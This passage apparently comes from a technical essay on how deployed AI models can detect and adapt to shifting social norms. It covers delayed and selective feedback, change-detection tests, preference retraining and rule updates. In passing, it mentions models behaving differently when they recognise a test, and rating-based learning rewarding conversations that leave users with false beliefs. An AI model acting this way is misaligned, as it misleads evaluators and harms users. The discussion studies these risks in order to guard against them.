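Under steady drift, the margin needed to allow for late feedback depends on the delay in days rather than in conversations, because a busier assistant has more rounds during the delay but the limit moves proportionally less in each. At the rate estimated from ratings of arguing, a week's delay calls for a negligible margin of about 0.00005. After a sudden drop, however, an assistant that follows the last known limit oversteps in $m+1$ rounds if feedback is $m$ rounds late, compared with one round if there is no delay. If the limit falls by 0.3 and an assistant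 with a million conversations a day finds out a day late, its total excess is about 300,000.

Late feedback also causes overcorrection. Suppose an assistant lowers its frankness by 0.1 after every complaint, and the limit drops from 0.7 to 0.4. With immediate feedback, it reaches 0.4 three rounds later and stops. With feedback five rounds late, it stays at 0.7 for six rounds, then falls past 0.4 to 0 because complaints about its earlier comments are still arriving. Smaller steps would reduce the overshoot but slow the response further.

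Abdullah, Elayoubi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Optimistic Constrained OCO with Memory via Delay Equivalence*, fill the gap with forecasts. Their system predicts the slopes that it hasn't received yet, acts on the predictions and corrects them when the feedback arrives. If the system knows the path length, its hard violation has the following order, where $\mathcal{E}_T$ is again the total squared error of the constraint forecasts:

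$$\left[(m+1)^{3/2}\sqrt{(1+P_T)\,\mathcal{E}_T} + (m+1)\right]\log T.$$

Regret has a similar bound without the logarithm, and neither bound requires strict feasibility. With useless forecasts, $\mathcal{E}_T$ grows in proportion to $T$, and a delay of ten rounds makes the first term 36 times as large as it would be without delay. Perfect forecasts reduce the violation to order $\log T$ for a given delay.

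Not knowing the path length $P_T$ weakens the guarantees more here than it did for Ader, which runs several step sizes at once on a problem without constraints. In the worst case, regret grows with $1+P_T$ instead of its square root, and the bound on hard violation is at least of order $T^{3/4}$, or about 32,000 over a million rounds. Abdullah and colleagues explain that different penalties for violations produce different combined losses. A system therefore can't try several penalties side by side and keep the best, as it can with step sizes.

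These bounds are too loose to be useful for an assistant that adjusts after every conversation. At a thousand conversations a day, feedback one day late means $m = 1{,}000$, which multiplies $\sqrt{T}$ by about 32,000. The assistant can avoid this by treating each day as one round and changing its frankness only between days. Then $m$ is 1, and if the norm is stable, the bound on average regret after a thousand days is about 9%, ignoring constants.

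Without constraints and against a fixed benchmark, delay is less harmful. Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026), in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, prove a regret bound of order

$$\sqrt{d_{\text{tot}}} + T^{3/4}\sqrt{k}$$

for a system that learns only the loss of the action it took, where $d_{\text{tot}}$ is the sum of all delays and $k$ the number of dimensions. In one dimension, over a million rounds with every report a thousand rounds late, the two terms are equal. The delay therefore only doubles the bound.

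### Users who never report

Users usually give no feedback. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined how 372 developers at Google used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The assistant had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but the developers rated only 0.6% of some 36,000 turns, or about one rating for every two developers. That is far too few to learn any one person's limits.

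If ratings came from a random 0.6% of rounds, the assistant could still follow the norm. It would wait 167 rounds for a rating on average, and in 99% of rounds its latest rating would be at most 765 rounds old. A margin of about $765d$, where $d$ is the drift per round, would cover the change in the norm over that time, and this margin is tiny if drift is slow. A million rounds would yield 6,000 ratings, so an average error of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ would rise from 0.1% with a rating every round to 1.3%.

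But ratings don't come from a random sample of rounds. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of the developers' messages and found that about 7% of turns were negative and 1% positive. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages and suggests that satisfied users often end the conversation instead. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) also found that positive feedback was rare in two large collections of chats.

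An assistant can't treat silence as approval, because users also fall silent when they are dissatisfied and leave. Developers at Google who stopped using their assistant had been slightly more negative in tone beforehand than those who stayed, and the correlation between tone and returning was 0.15. If offended users tend to leave, the user base will seem to grow more tolerant even though nobody's standards have changed.

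Selective reporting undermines even LEDGER's guarantee for budget violation, which depends on feedback errors averaging zero. Suppose users who mind a comment are less likely to report it, so the reports understate the excess by an average of 0.05 per round. LEDGER could then keep the reported balance near zero while the true excess grew by 50,000 over a million rounds.

A system that learns which action is best can fail in the same way. Mahrooghi, Moradi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-armed Bandits with Missing Outcome*, warn that its regret may be proportional to the number of rounds, $T$, if it ignores missing outcomes or assumes that they are missing at random. For example, if blunt comments offend 10% of users and one in twenty of those complains, they draw 0.5 complaints per hundred comments. If sarcastic comments offend 20% and one in a hundred of those complains, they draw 0.2.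 An assistant that minimises complaints will settle on sarcasm and offend 100,000 more people per million conversations than if it had been blunt.

The people who give feedback can also change over time. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 interactions that Claude users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share of conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions rose over the year. Users may have become more vulnerable or more willing to say so, but different people may also have started giving ratings. As models improve, fewer users complain about simple failures, so every other kind of conversation makes up a larger share of the ratings.

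Ratings can miss harm that users don't recognise. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them received more approval than average. Conversations where users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it received much less. A system that learns from ratings would therefore be encouraged to repeat the first kind of conversation, even though it would be discouraged from repeating the second.

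City governments have the same problem with complaints. If a neighbourhood reports few fallen branches, it may have few, or its residents may not bother to report them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, separated the two explanations by using duplicate reports. The first report shows that a problem exists, and the number of further reports shows how readily people report it:

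$$\text{reporting rate} = \frac{\text{further reports}}{\text{total days observed after the first report}}.$$

If ten known problems draw a total of 40 further reports over 20 days, each problem draws an average of 0.2 reports a day, so the first report of a new problem takes five days on average. By this method, residents of Manhattan took an estimated 2.2 days to report a typical hazardous tree, and residents of Queens took 4.3 days. For a typical problem with roots or pavements, the estimates were 111 and 221 days. A city that responded to reports in the order they arrived would serve Manhattan sooner, even if both boroughs had the same problems.

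The method requires several people to come across the same problem independently, so it doesn't suit bed bugs in one flat and wouldn't suit a private conversation, which has only one witness. It might work for an answer that an assistant gives to many users in the same words.

Developers can also collect some evidence that doesn't depend on who complains. *Scaling the Queue* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2026) combined 9.6 million reports from New Yorkers with a million ratings by government inspectors, which were sparser but unbiased. The developers of an assistant could similarly ask randomly chosen users whether a comment was acceptable. If 10% of users were offended, a thousand answers would be enough to estimate that share to within about two percentage points. Some people would refuse to answer, but the developers would know whom they had asked and could check whether those who refused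 had been having different kinds of conversation.

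## Detecting that a norm has changed

A change detector is a rule for deciding when users' verdicts on an assistant's replies, called labels, justify an alarm that a norm has changed. Suppose an assistant asks for a label on one reply in a hundred, and for months 2% of the labels have been objections. Then the latest hundred labels include five objections. Chance alone produces five or more in about one batch in twenty, so a developer who took every such batch as a sign of a new norm would often be wrong.

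### False alarms and delay

Two measures of a detector's performance are the mean number of labels between false alarms while nothing is changing and the detection delay, which is the number of labels between a real change and the alarm. A more sensitive detector has a shorter delay but more false alarms.

*Beyond boundaries* (2024), an account of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains how he made this trade-off precise. The developer first sets a minimum average interval between false alarms. The best detector is the one that meets this requirement with the shortest expected delay in the worst case, considering every possible time of change and every possible sequence of labels before it. The earlier labels matter because a series of unusually contented users just before a change can hide its first effects.

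### The cumulative-sum test

The cumulative-sum test, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running score of the evidence for a change. Suppose the developer wants to detect a rise in objections from 2% to 3%. The test runs as follows:

1. The score starts at zero.
2. Each objection adds $\log(0.03/0.02) = 0.405$, because objections are 1.5 times as likely at the new rate as at the old one.
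3. Each label without an objection subtracts $\log(0.98/0.97) = 0.0103$.
4. If the score falls below zero, the test resets it to zero.
5. The alarm sounds when the score reaches a threshold.

In symbols, with $p_0$ and $p_1$ for the probability of label $X_n$ before and after the change,

$$S_n = \max\left\{0,\ S_{n-1} + \log\frac{p_1(X_n)}{p_0(X_n)}\right\}.$$

One objection raises the score about as much as 40 labels without an objection lower it. At an objection rate of 2%, the score keeps returning to zero, while at 3% it rises by an average of 0.0022 per label. As in a budget violation, the score can't fall below zero, so a long period without objections doesn't offset later ones.

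If the labels are independent and the developer knows both rates, no other detector does better by Lorden's criterion, as *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) notes. The average climb per label after the change is the information in each label,

$$I = 0.03\,\log\frac{0.03}{0.02} + 0.97\,\log\frac{0.97}{0.98} \approx 0.0022.$$

*Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives the usual approximation for the delay, which is the logarithm of the mean time between false alarms divided by this information. If the developer accepts one false alarm per 100,000 labels, then

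$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\log 100{,}000}{I} = \frac{11.5}{0.0022} \approx 5{,}200 \text{ labels}.$$

Since only one reply in a hundred gets a label, the assistant sends about 520,000 replies before the alarm. That takes about half a day at a million conversations a day, or 17 months at a thousand a day. At either volume, the number of replies that drew an objection, or would have if labeled, is about 5,200 higher than it would have been at the old rate.

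The approximation is accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare, and here it is too pessimistic. With the threshold at 11.5, false alarms would be tens of millions of labels apart. A developer could use simulations to lower the threshold until false alarms came every 100,000 labels, which would cut the delay to about 2,000 labels.

Making false alarms rarer adds little delay. Allowing ten times as many labels between false alarms delays detection by only about 1,000 labels, because the delay grows with the logarithm of that interval. Watching many norms separately adds more delay. If a developer runs a hundred detectors, one for each kind of comment and audience, each receives a hundredth of the labels. With the same threshold, they raise no more false alarms in total than a single detector would, but each still needs about 5,200 labels of its own to detect a rise to 3%. At 10,000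 labels a day in total, that takes 52 days instead of half a day.

### Small changes and gradual ones

The delay depends far more on the size of the change. The next table uses the same approximation and assumes the developer set the test for exactly the change that occurs.

| Objections rise from 2% to | Delay in labels | Delay in replies |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1,450 | 145,000 |
| 3% | 5,200 | 520,000 |
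| 2.5% | 19,500 | 1.95 million |
| 2.1% | 459,000 | 45.9 million |

Halving a small change makes the delay about four times as long, because the information per label is roughly proportional to the square of the change:

$$I \approx \frac{(p_1-p_0)^2}{2\,p_0(1-p_0)},$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ now stand for the two objection rates. For an assistant with a thousand conversations a day, the last row of the table amounts to 126 years.

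Detection is even worse when the test is designed for the wrong size of change. In a test designed for a rise to 3%, the score rises on average only when the objection rate is above 2.47%. If the rate rises to 2.4% and stays there, the score still falls on average, and only a chance run of objections will trigger the alarm.

This is why gradual drift is harder to detect than a sudden jump. Suppose the objection rate climbs steadily from 2% to 3% over 100,000 labels. The score does not tend to rise until the rate passes 2.47%, about 47,000 labels after the drift began, and it takes roughly another 23,500 labels to reach the threshold. By then the objection rate is 2.7%, and the labels include nearly 250 more objections than the old rate would have produced. A sudden jump to 3% produces 52 extra objections before the score reaches the threshold.

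A developer can also hide gradual drift by updating the baseline too often. If the baseline is the average of the previous 20,000 labels, the test compares the current rate with one only about 0.1 percentage points lower. The table shows how long a difference of that size takes to detect.

### Letting the window adjust itself

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, describe a detector that doesn't need either rate in advance. Their method, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent labels. After each new label, it tries every way of splitting the window into an older part with $n_0$ labels and a newer part with $n_1$. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than

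$$\sqrt{\frac12\left(\frac1{n_0}+\frac1{n_1}\right)\log\frac{4(n_0+n_1)}{\delta}},$$

it drops the oldest labels and checks again. The window therefore grows while the rate is stable and shrinks after a change. If nothing has changed, the chance of a false cut at any one step is at most $\delta$. The guarantee assumes independent labels with values in a fixed range, such as 0 to 1.

ADWIN needs many more labels than the cumulative-sum test because it starts with so little information. With a million old labels and $\delta$ at one in 100,000, it needs about 155,000 new labels to detect a rise from 2% to 3%, some thirty times the 5,200 that test needs. Its formula must also hold for labels that vary much more than rare objections do. Bifet and Gavaldà also offer a threshold that uses the measured variance, which reduces the requirement to about 14,000 labels but relies on a normal approximation.

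Under steady drift, ADWIN finds a sensible window length by itself. If the rate moves by $d$ per label, the averages of the two halves of a window of length $W$ differ by $dW/2$, while the noise in that difference shrinks like $1/\sqrt{W}$. The difference and the noise match when $W$ is of order $d^{-2/3}$. The best schedule for fixed restarts scales with drift in the same way, but it requires an estimate of the drift beforehand.

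### Betting against the old norm

Users' verdicts are rarely independent. A news story about a cruel chatbot can make thousands of users more easily offended on the same day. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) develops a family of tests whose false-alarm guarantee holds under this kind of dependence.

Their method is easiest to understand as a series of bets. Before each label, a gambler adds one pound to a pot and stakes the whole pot on objections having become more common. An objection multiplies the pot by 1.5, and any other label multiplies it by 0.97/0.98. These are the same ratios as in the cumulative-sum test. If $L_n$ is the multiplier for label $n$, the pot follows

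$$M_n = L_n\,(M_{n-1} + 1).$$

As long as the chance of an objection is at most 2%, whatever happened before, every bet is fair or unfavourable, so the expected pot is never larger than the money paid in, which is one pound per label. An e-detector is any non-negative process whose expected value, under the same condition, is no larger than the expected number of labels so far, whenever the gambler decides to stop.

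Suppose the alarm sounds when the pot reaches £100,000. The pot then holds at least £100,000, so the expected number of labels before a false alarm is at least 100,000. This argument doesn't require independent labels or a constant objection rate. If the labels are independent, the alarm takes a little over 2,000 labels to detect a rise in the objection rate to 3%, about the same as a cumulative-sum test tuned by simulation.

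An average of e-detectors is itself an e-detector, so the monitor can combine several that are set for rises of different sizes. With four detectors, set for rises to 2.2%, 2.5%, 3% and 4%, the average is always at least a quarter of the highest detector's value. If the rate rises to 3%, using the average adds at most about 630 labels to the delay, compared with using only the detector set for 3%.

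Shin and colleagues tried their method on the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team's scores from 2010 to 2018. Basketball results are hard to describe with a standard probability model, so they assumed only that no game's margin exceeded 80 points. They allowed one false alarm per 1,000 games, which is more than ten seasons. The alarm sounded in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

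The developer still has to state what counts as normal. If objections sometimes reach 2.5% in an ordinary bad week, a ceiling of 2% flags that week as a change, while a ceiling of 2.5% misses small but lasting rises. Conformal martingales, which fit into the same framework, need no ceiling. They test whether the order of the labels matters, since under a stable norm every order should be equally likely. But if users object more often on Mondays than on Saturdays, the order matters every week, and the test can raise an alarm even though the norm has not changed.

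### Restarting or forgetting

When an alarm signals that a norm has changed, a system can discard what it has learned and start again. It can also do without alarms by forgetting continuously, giving each observation less weight as it ages. Its designers must then choose how fast it forgets, and the best rate depends on how fast the norm changes.

Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, proposed a way to restart at the right times without knowing that speed. Their method, MASTER, takes any learning algorithm that works well in a stable environment and runs it in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds. Each block contains one copy of the algorithm that lasts for the whole block, and shorter copies that begin at random times. The shortest copy in progress chooses the action. MASTER then restarts if either of two things happens:

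- A short copy earns much more than the optimistic forecasts since the start of the block allow, which suggests that some action has become better.
- Rewards fall well short of the forecasts, which suggests that the chosen actions have become worse.

The claimed dynamic regret, apart from logarithms, is of order

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{LT},\ V_T^{1/3}T^{2/3} + \sqrt{T}\right\},$$

where $L$ is one more than the number of changes. No algorithm could improve on this order even if it knew $L$ and $V_T$.

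Later work has undermined much of this result. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, calculated that MASTER's thresholds are so high that neither test can trigger in fewer than 1.24 billion rounds, or 3.4 years for an assistant with a million conversations a day. The regret bound stays above the worst possible regret until about 400 trillion rounds, or about a million years at that rate. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, report that an error in the regret analysis also makes the published proof invalid. The idea of testing for change at several time scales may still be sound.

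An ordinary change detector is a more practical trigger. Gerogiannis and colleagues combine one with a standard learning algorithm and a schedule of forced trials in their 2026 paper. Without forced trials, an assistant that never makes blunt comments would not learn that people had come to accept them.

Their theorem requires changes to be large enough to detect and far enough apart, and its schedule makes forced trials extremely rare. Over a million rounds with eleven levels of frankness, the schedule would force an assistant to try each level once at the start and not again unless an alarm triggered a restart. In experiments with a limited number of actions, the researchers also gave the detector the results of the system's ordinary choices.

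Simulations in three randomly drifting environments compared restarting after an alarm with continuous forgetting. At the slowest drift, forgetting had 7.3 times as much regret as restarting in one environment and 3.4 times as much in another, even though it was given the true amount of variation. Faster drift reversed the order in two of the three environments. Slow drift looks like stability for long periods, so a system that keeps all its evidence does well until the accumulated change sets off an alarm. With fast drift, the evidence goes out of date before any reliable alarm can sound. Everyday manners change slowly enough to favour restarts, provided that the system still notices when small changes have added up.

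The method also did well on recorded data, including clicks on Yahoo news stories and on advertisements. These tests replayed old logs, so the people recorded in them could not react to what the system did. A click also shows interest rather than acceptance; a cruel joke, for example, may attract many clicks.

### One alarm, several causes

None of these detectors can identify why the objection rate rose. Suppose that 10% of users mind a typical reply and one in five of them says so when asked, which gives the usual rate of 2%. At least four changes could raise the rate to 3%, and the cumulative-sum test would take about 5,200 labels to detect any one of them.

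To tell them apart, developers need comparisons in which only one thing can vary. One is a fixed audit panel, a group of people who judge replies at regular intervals. Panel members give a verdict on every reply they read, so a change in how readily the public complains does not affect the results, and neither does the arrival of new users. The other is a frozen reference model, an old version whose replies to a fixed set of requests the developers keep. If the panel judges old and current replies together without knowing which is which, the pattern points to the cause:

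| Cause | How objections reach 3% | Panel's verdict on old replies | Panel's verdict on current replies | Objections from long-standing users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The norm became stricter | 15% mind, one in five says so | Worse | Worse | Rise |
| An update made replies blunter | 15% mind, one in five says so | Same | Worse | Rise |
| People complain more readily | 10% mind, three in ten say so | Same | Same | Rise |
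| New users arrived | A quarter of users are new, and 6% of their labels are objections | Same | Same | No change |

Several causes can also operate at once. Suppose the panel now rejects 5 percentage points more of the old replies than it did a year ago, and its rejection rate for current replies is 8 points above that same year-ago rate. The stricter norm then accounts for about 5 of the 8 points, and changes in the model account for about 3.

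An e-detector can continuously monitor for changes that come from the model. Shin and colleagues describe a version for two streams of data that start out alike and may drift together. The alarm responds only when the streams diverge. If the streams are verdicts on old and current replies, a stricter norm affects both and shouldn't set off the alarm, whereas a model that has become blunter affects only the verdicts on current replies.

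### How precise the comparison is

Kaplan's instrument, published in October 2026, measures the model's part of a change without a human panel. It asks two versions of a model the same questions, and a third, fixed model judges all the answers. Any bias in the judge cancels in the comparison as long as it is the same for both versions.

Kaplan first checked what the instrument reports when nothing has changed. Each version answered every question twice, and the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points on the questions about self-interest. The smallest change that the instrument detects 80% of the time is

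$$2.8 \times \text{standard error}.$$

With 30 questions, each in six wordings, this came to between 3 and 11 points, depending on the model and the trait. Halving it would take four times as many questions. A better judge would hardly help, because most of the noise came from the models' own randomness.

By the same calculation, developers would need about 680 independent verdicts from a human panel each time to detect a rise from 10% to 15% in the share of replies that the panel rejects. They would need more in practice, since verdicts from the same person tend to be similar. Panel members should also judge some replies twice, so that developers can measure how often people contradict themselves.

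Kaplan also found that running the same model on different servers shifted its results by up to about 3 points, so a frozen model may not behave identically for years. Stored replies avoid this problem. In a preliminary run of Kaplan's, a score averaged over seven traits showed no clear change, although one trait had worsened by about 18 points. A panel should therefore report on bluntness, privacy and other norms separately.

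Kaplan tested the instrument on two small retrained models, not on a provider's updates. The questions also looked like tests, which matters if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Developers could reduce this risk by including real users' requests.

### What a fixed panel misses

A survey panel whose members never change can detect people changing their minds, but not cohort replacement, in which younger generations take the place of older ones. A panel of Americans recruited in 1973 and never renewed would have shown a clear fall in acceptance of same-sex relations by 1991, although opinion in the whole population had barely changed.

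The arrival of new users raises the same difficulty on a shorter time scale. If a quarter of an assistant's users now come from a group that dislikes blunt comments, the assistant faces a stricter audience even though nobody's standards have changed. Developers who dismissed the alarm because the panel's verdicts were stable would keep offending the new users. They could instead replace part of the panel each year with current users, and have old and new members judge the same stored replies. Changes in the continuing members' verdicts would show how far people have changed their minds, and differences between their verdicts and the new members' would show how far the audience has changed.

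## Updating a deployed language model as preferences and rules change

Once developers conclude that a norm has changed, they still have to change what the assistant does. They can retrain the language model on newer judgements, or leave the model unchanged and adjust a small profile of each user. They can also let users state new rules that override their earlier ones, or rewrite the company's own rules for the model.

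### Retraining with older judgements fading out

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model directly on people's comparisons of answers. It gives a judgement from three years ago the same weight as one from yesterday, so if people have changed their minds in between, it treats the contradiction as noise. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) introduces non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), which gives older judgements less weight.

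The method assumes that people score answers, and that the scores can change. If $r(x,a,t)$ is the score of answer $a$ to request $x$ at time $t$, the chance that someone prefers $a$ to $a'$ is

$$P(a \succ a' \mid x, t) = \sigma\big(r(x,a,t) - r(x,a',t)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores win equally often, and an answer that scores 1 point higher than the other wins 73% of the time. Ordinary DPO uses the same formula without $t$.

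To learn the scores that hold at the current time $T$, NS-DPO multiplies each judgement's part of the training loss by $\gamma^{T-t-1}$, where $t$ is the time step of the judgement and the discount $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the newest judgements have a weight of 1, those ten steps older have a weight of 0.60, and those fifty steps older have a weight of 0.08.

Suppose the developers have 100 time steps of data with equally many judgements in each, and the norm reversed 20 steps ago. Without a discount, only 20% of the weight supports the new norm, and the model learns the old one. With a discount of $\gamma = 0.95$, the new norm has 65% of the weight. The new norm gains a majority of the weight 14 steps after the change, which is over a year if each step is a month. A discount of 0.8 would cut this to four steps, but the model would then learn from the equivalent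 of only five steps of data instead of 20. Restarting an algorithm at fixed intervals involves the same trade-off.

Son and colleagues prove a bound on how far the retrained model's expected score at time $T$ falls short of the best possible. Apart from logarithms, it has order

$$\frac{d\,\sqrt{B_T}}{n^{1/4}},$$

where $n$ is the number of judgements, $d$ the number of features that describe an answer, and $B_T$ the total distance that the ideal parameters move. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many judgements if the total drift stays the same. If preferences drift steadily, $B_T$ grows with the length of the record, and a longer record doesn't improve the guarantee.

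The proof makes several assumptions:

- The model scores an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features, and training changes only the weights.
- Features and weights are bounded, and only one set of weights is ideal at each time.
- The developers know a limit on $B_T$, which determines the discount.
- The starting model's answers vary enough to reveal the effect of every feature.
- Every time step supplies a similar number of judgements.

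A company that collects judgements in occasional large batches violates the last assumption.

### Tests on simulated drift

The experiments used Llama-2-7b-chat, a small language model from 2023, and simulated the drift. In one, 10,000 judgements gradually shifted from American answers on global issues to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. NS-DPO correctly predicted the final preferences for more than 60% of new pairs of answers, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the date of each judgement to the prompt made no meaningful difference.

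In another experiment, one automatic judge replaced another partway through, which reversed between half and all of the judgements. When the switch came late and reversed most judgements, the accuracy of NS-DPO and ordinary DPO differed by as much as 20%. When nothing changed, the two methods did equally well, so a developer who is unsure whether preferences have drifted seems to lose little by using NS-DPO.

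These figures measure whether the model scores the preferred answer higher, which doesn't guarantee that it will write such answers. In a third experiment, Son and colleagues also used the date of the change to set the discount. By their formula, a change at step 51 of 100 gives $\gamma = 0.91$ and one at step 81 gives 0.76. A developer would have to estimate that date with a change detector. But the exact discount may not matter much, since in a small artificial problem every discount from 0.5 to 0.97 gave an accuracy above 80%.

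*Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) applies a similar decay within a single conversation, where what a user wants can change from one message to the next. It describes its framework as the first to build such decay into preference training, although Son and colleagues had already done so for timestamped judgements.

Preference training may also be the wrong stage for changing a model's values. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the stances that models took on contested topics. The models acquired these stances during training on example answers, and three methods of preference training, including DPO, then hardly changed them. This result comes from two popular general-purpose datasets. Judgements collected to teach one new norm might have more effect, but developers may need to write new example answers as well.

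### Changing one norm without disturbing others

NS-DPO discounts every judgement by its age, including judgements about norms that have not changed. American disapproval of extramarital sex has barely moved in 50 years, so old judgements about it are still good evidence. *Beyond Static Models* describes a more general objective that adds a penalty for departing from earlier behaviour:

$$\text{loss on current preferences} + \lambda \times \text{distance from earlier versions of the model}.$$

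An optional extra term rewards the model for retaining stored examples of past preferences. A large $\lambda$ protects old norms that still hold, but it also slows the change the developers want. A single value of $\lambda$ can't adequately protect those norms while allowing that change unless the developers measure the distance only on topics where the norm is stable.

*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that models trained on good answers from one domain became misaligned in another where the same advice would be wrong. Its example is advice to preserve data, which is right for a researcher who wants others to be able to reproduce a study but wrong for an app that holds its users' personal data. Adding general alignment data didn't remove the problem, but adding data from the affected domain did. Developers therefore have to test whether an updated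 model still follows the norms that the update wasn't meant to change.

### Updating a profile and leaving the model alone

Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026), in *PREFER*, avoid retraining altogether. Their system summarises product reviews for each shopper. It keeps a profile of how much the shopper cares about each of ten aspects of a product, such as colour or texture, and uses it to select sentences from the reviews. A language model that never changes rewrites these sentences as a summary. The shopper then rates the summary, and the system updates the weight $w_k$ of each aspect:

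$$w_k \leftarrow \frac{w_k\, e^{\eta \tilde f z_k}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{\eta \tilde f z_j}}.$$

Here $\tilde f$ is the rating minus the shopper's recent average, $z_k$ is the share of the selected sentences that concern aspect $k$, and $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose a profile has two aspects, durability and price, each with a weight of 0.5. A summary that is 80% about durability and 20% about price gets a rating 0.2 above average. With $\eta = 1$, the weight on durability rises to 0.53 and the weight on price falls to 0.47. A minimum weight keeps any aspect from disappearing.

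Roy and colleagues tested the system on a simulated shopper whose interest moved gradually from one aspect to another. The profile lagged behind the shopper's interest because each rating arrives only after the summary. A version that always chose the sentences that best matched the current profile recovered only weakly, because it kept showing the old aspect and learned little about the new one. A version that added some randomness recovered better. When tastes were stable, the randomness lowered a measure of usefulness only slightly, from 0.400 to 0.398.

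The profile has to stay small. Over 100 rounds, learning improved the match between the selected sentences and the shopper's interests by 0.42 with five aspects but by only 0.07 with 25, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. One rating per summary gives little information about each of 25 weights, and an assistant's norms for frankness, privacy, humour and so on would soon add up to at least that many. The step size also shrinks over time, so the system will probably adapt more slowly when a long-standing user's preferences change than when a new user's do. The recommender in *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026) has a regret bound that depends instead on a window of recent rounds. A shorter window excludes more outdated evidence but makes the estimates noisier.

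A simpler approach is to put recent feedback into the language model's prompt. When Roy and colleagues tried this with a small model, Gemma-3-4B, its average rating was 0.47 with or without the feedback, compared with 0.70 for PREFER. A larger model might make better use of the feedback.

Most of this evidence comes from simulated shoppers, and the summaries could not change their tastes as they might change a real shopper's. When another language model played the shopper, learning raised the average rating by only 0.02. In a separate study, 61 people chose the personalised summary over a generic one in 70% of comparisons, but the study did not test whether the system could follow a change in taste.

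Roy and colleagues also prove a bound on dynamic regret. With ten aspects and one complete change of taste in 100 rounds, the bound is about 70% of the largest possible regret, even with a well-chosen constant step size. This regret compares profiles on the ratings and sentences that occurred, and ignores what would have happened if the system had selected other sentences. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that low regret therefore doesn't prove that the profile matches the shopper's real preferences.

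### Instructions that override earlier instructions

When people announce a change, the system can apply it directly. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, imagine a user named Karli who first tells an assistant, "Do not share my medical records." After she marries, she says it may tell her husband about her prescriptions. After she has children, she says it must share her health conditions with them.

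Their system stores each statement as a rule with a behaviour, the circumstances in which it applies, and whether the behaviour is required, optional or forbidden. Before acting, the system tries to prove that the person permits the action. If it can't, it treats the action as forbidden. This default suits private information, but the developer can reverse it for harmless acts such as sitting down. The rules only block actions, so the system treats required and optional behaviours the same way.

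When a permission and a prohibition conflict, the outcome depends on which is broader and sometimes on which came later:

| Earlier statement | Later statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not share my medical records | You may tell my husband my prescriptions | He may learn her prescriptions, and the rest stays private |
| You must share my health conditions with my children | Do not share my medical records | Her children may no longer learn her conditions |
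| Do not tell my husband my prescriptions | You may share my medical records | Everyone may see the records, but he may not learn her prescriptions |
| Do not upset my husband | You may share my medical records | The system may share them unless that would upset him |

The last two results would be the same if Karli had spoken in the opposite order. A broad prohibition therefore cancels every earlier, narrower permission, while a broad permission leaves narrower prohibitions in place. If Karli meant the third row to include her husband, she has to say so specifically. The system errs towards privacy, so it adapts faster when a person becomes stricter than when they become more permissive.

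Olson and colleagues prove that their rules never classify the same action as both permitted and forbidden. They also built a chatbot, SocialBot, that stores people's likes and shares them only with permission. In one test dialogue, Plato tells the bot that he likes juice and soda. He forbids it to share his drink preferences with Socrates but permits it to share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the bot should decline to answer, because the ban on sharing drink preferences also covers juice.

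SocialBot gave the right answer in all 1,536 artificial dialogues, which cover every type of conflict. Olson and colleagues wrote the correct answers themselves, so the test shows that SocialBot applies the rules as they intended, not that people like Plato would agree with the result. The test also covers only one kind of action, and SocialBot can't weigh one person's rules against another's. It can apply a rule about medical records to a prescription only if prescriptions are already classified as medical records. It also can't follow a norm that changes without anyone saying so.

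### Rewriting the published rules

A company can change its assistant's behaviour towards everyone by revising its own rules. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record revisions of the company's Model Spec. After an update on 12 September 2025, the notes list three more:

| Date | Days since the previous listed revision | Main changes | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October 2025 | 45 | Extended guidance on self-harm to delusions and mania; added a section on users' ties to other people | To support users' well-being and clarify how models handle instructions |
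| 18 December 2025 | 52 | Added principles for users aged 13 to 17 | To give teenagers clearer boundaries and stronger real-world support |
| 18 August 2026 | 243 | Added guidance on relationships with teenagers and on false premises; removed advice for older models | To clarify principles and remove outdated guidance |

None of these entries cites evidence that a public norm had changed. The September update did include improvements based on a public consultation, but most of its changes dealt with models that can take actions for users. OpenAI says that updates usually respond to feedback, problems found in testing, changes in company policy, or new capabilities and products. The interval between revisions is therefore weak evidence of how fast norms change. Some revisions also correct rules that were inadequate from the start rather than respond to a change in norms.

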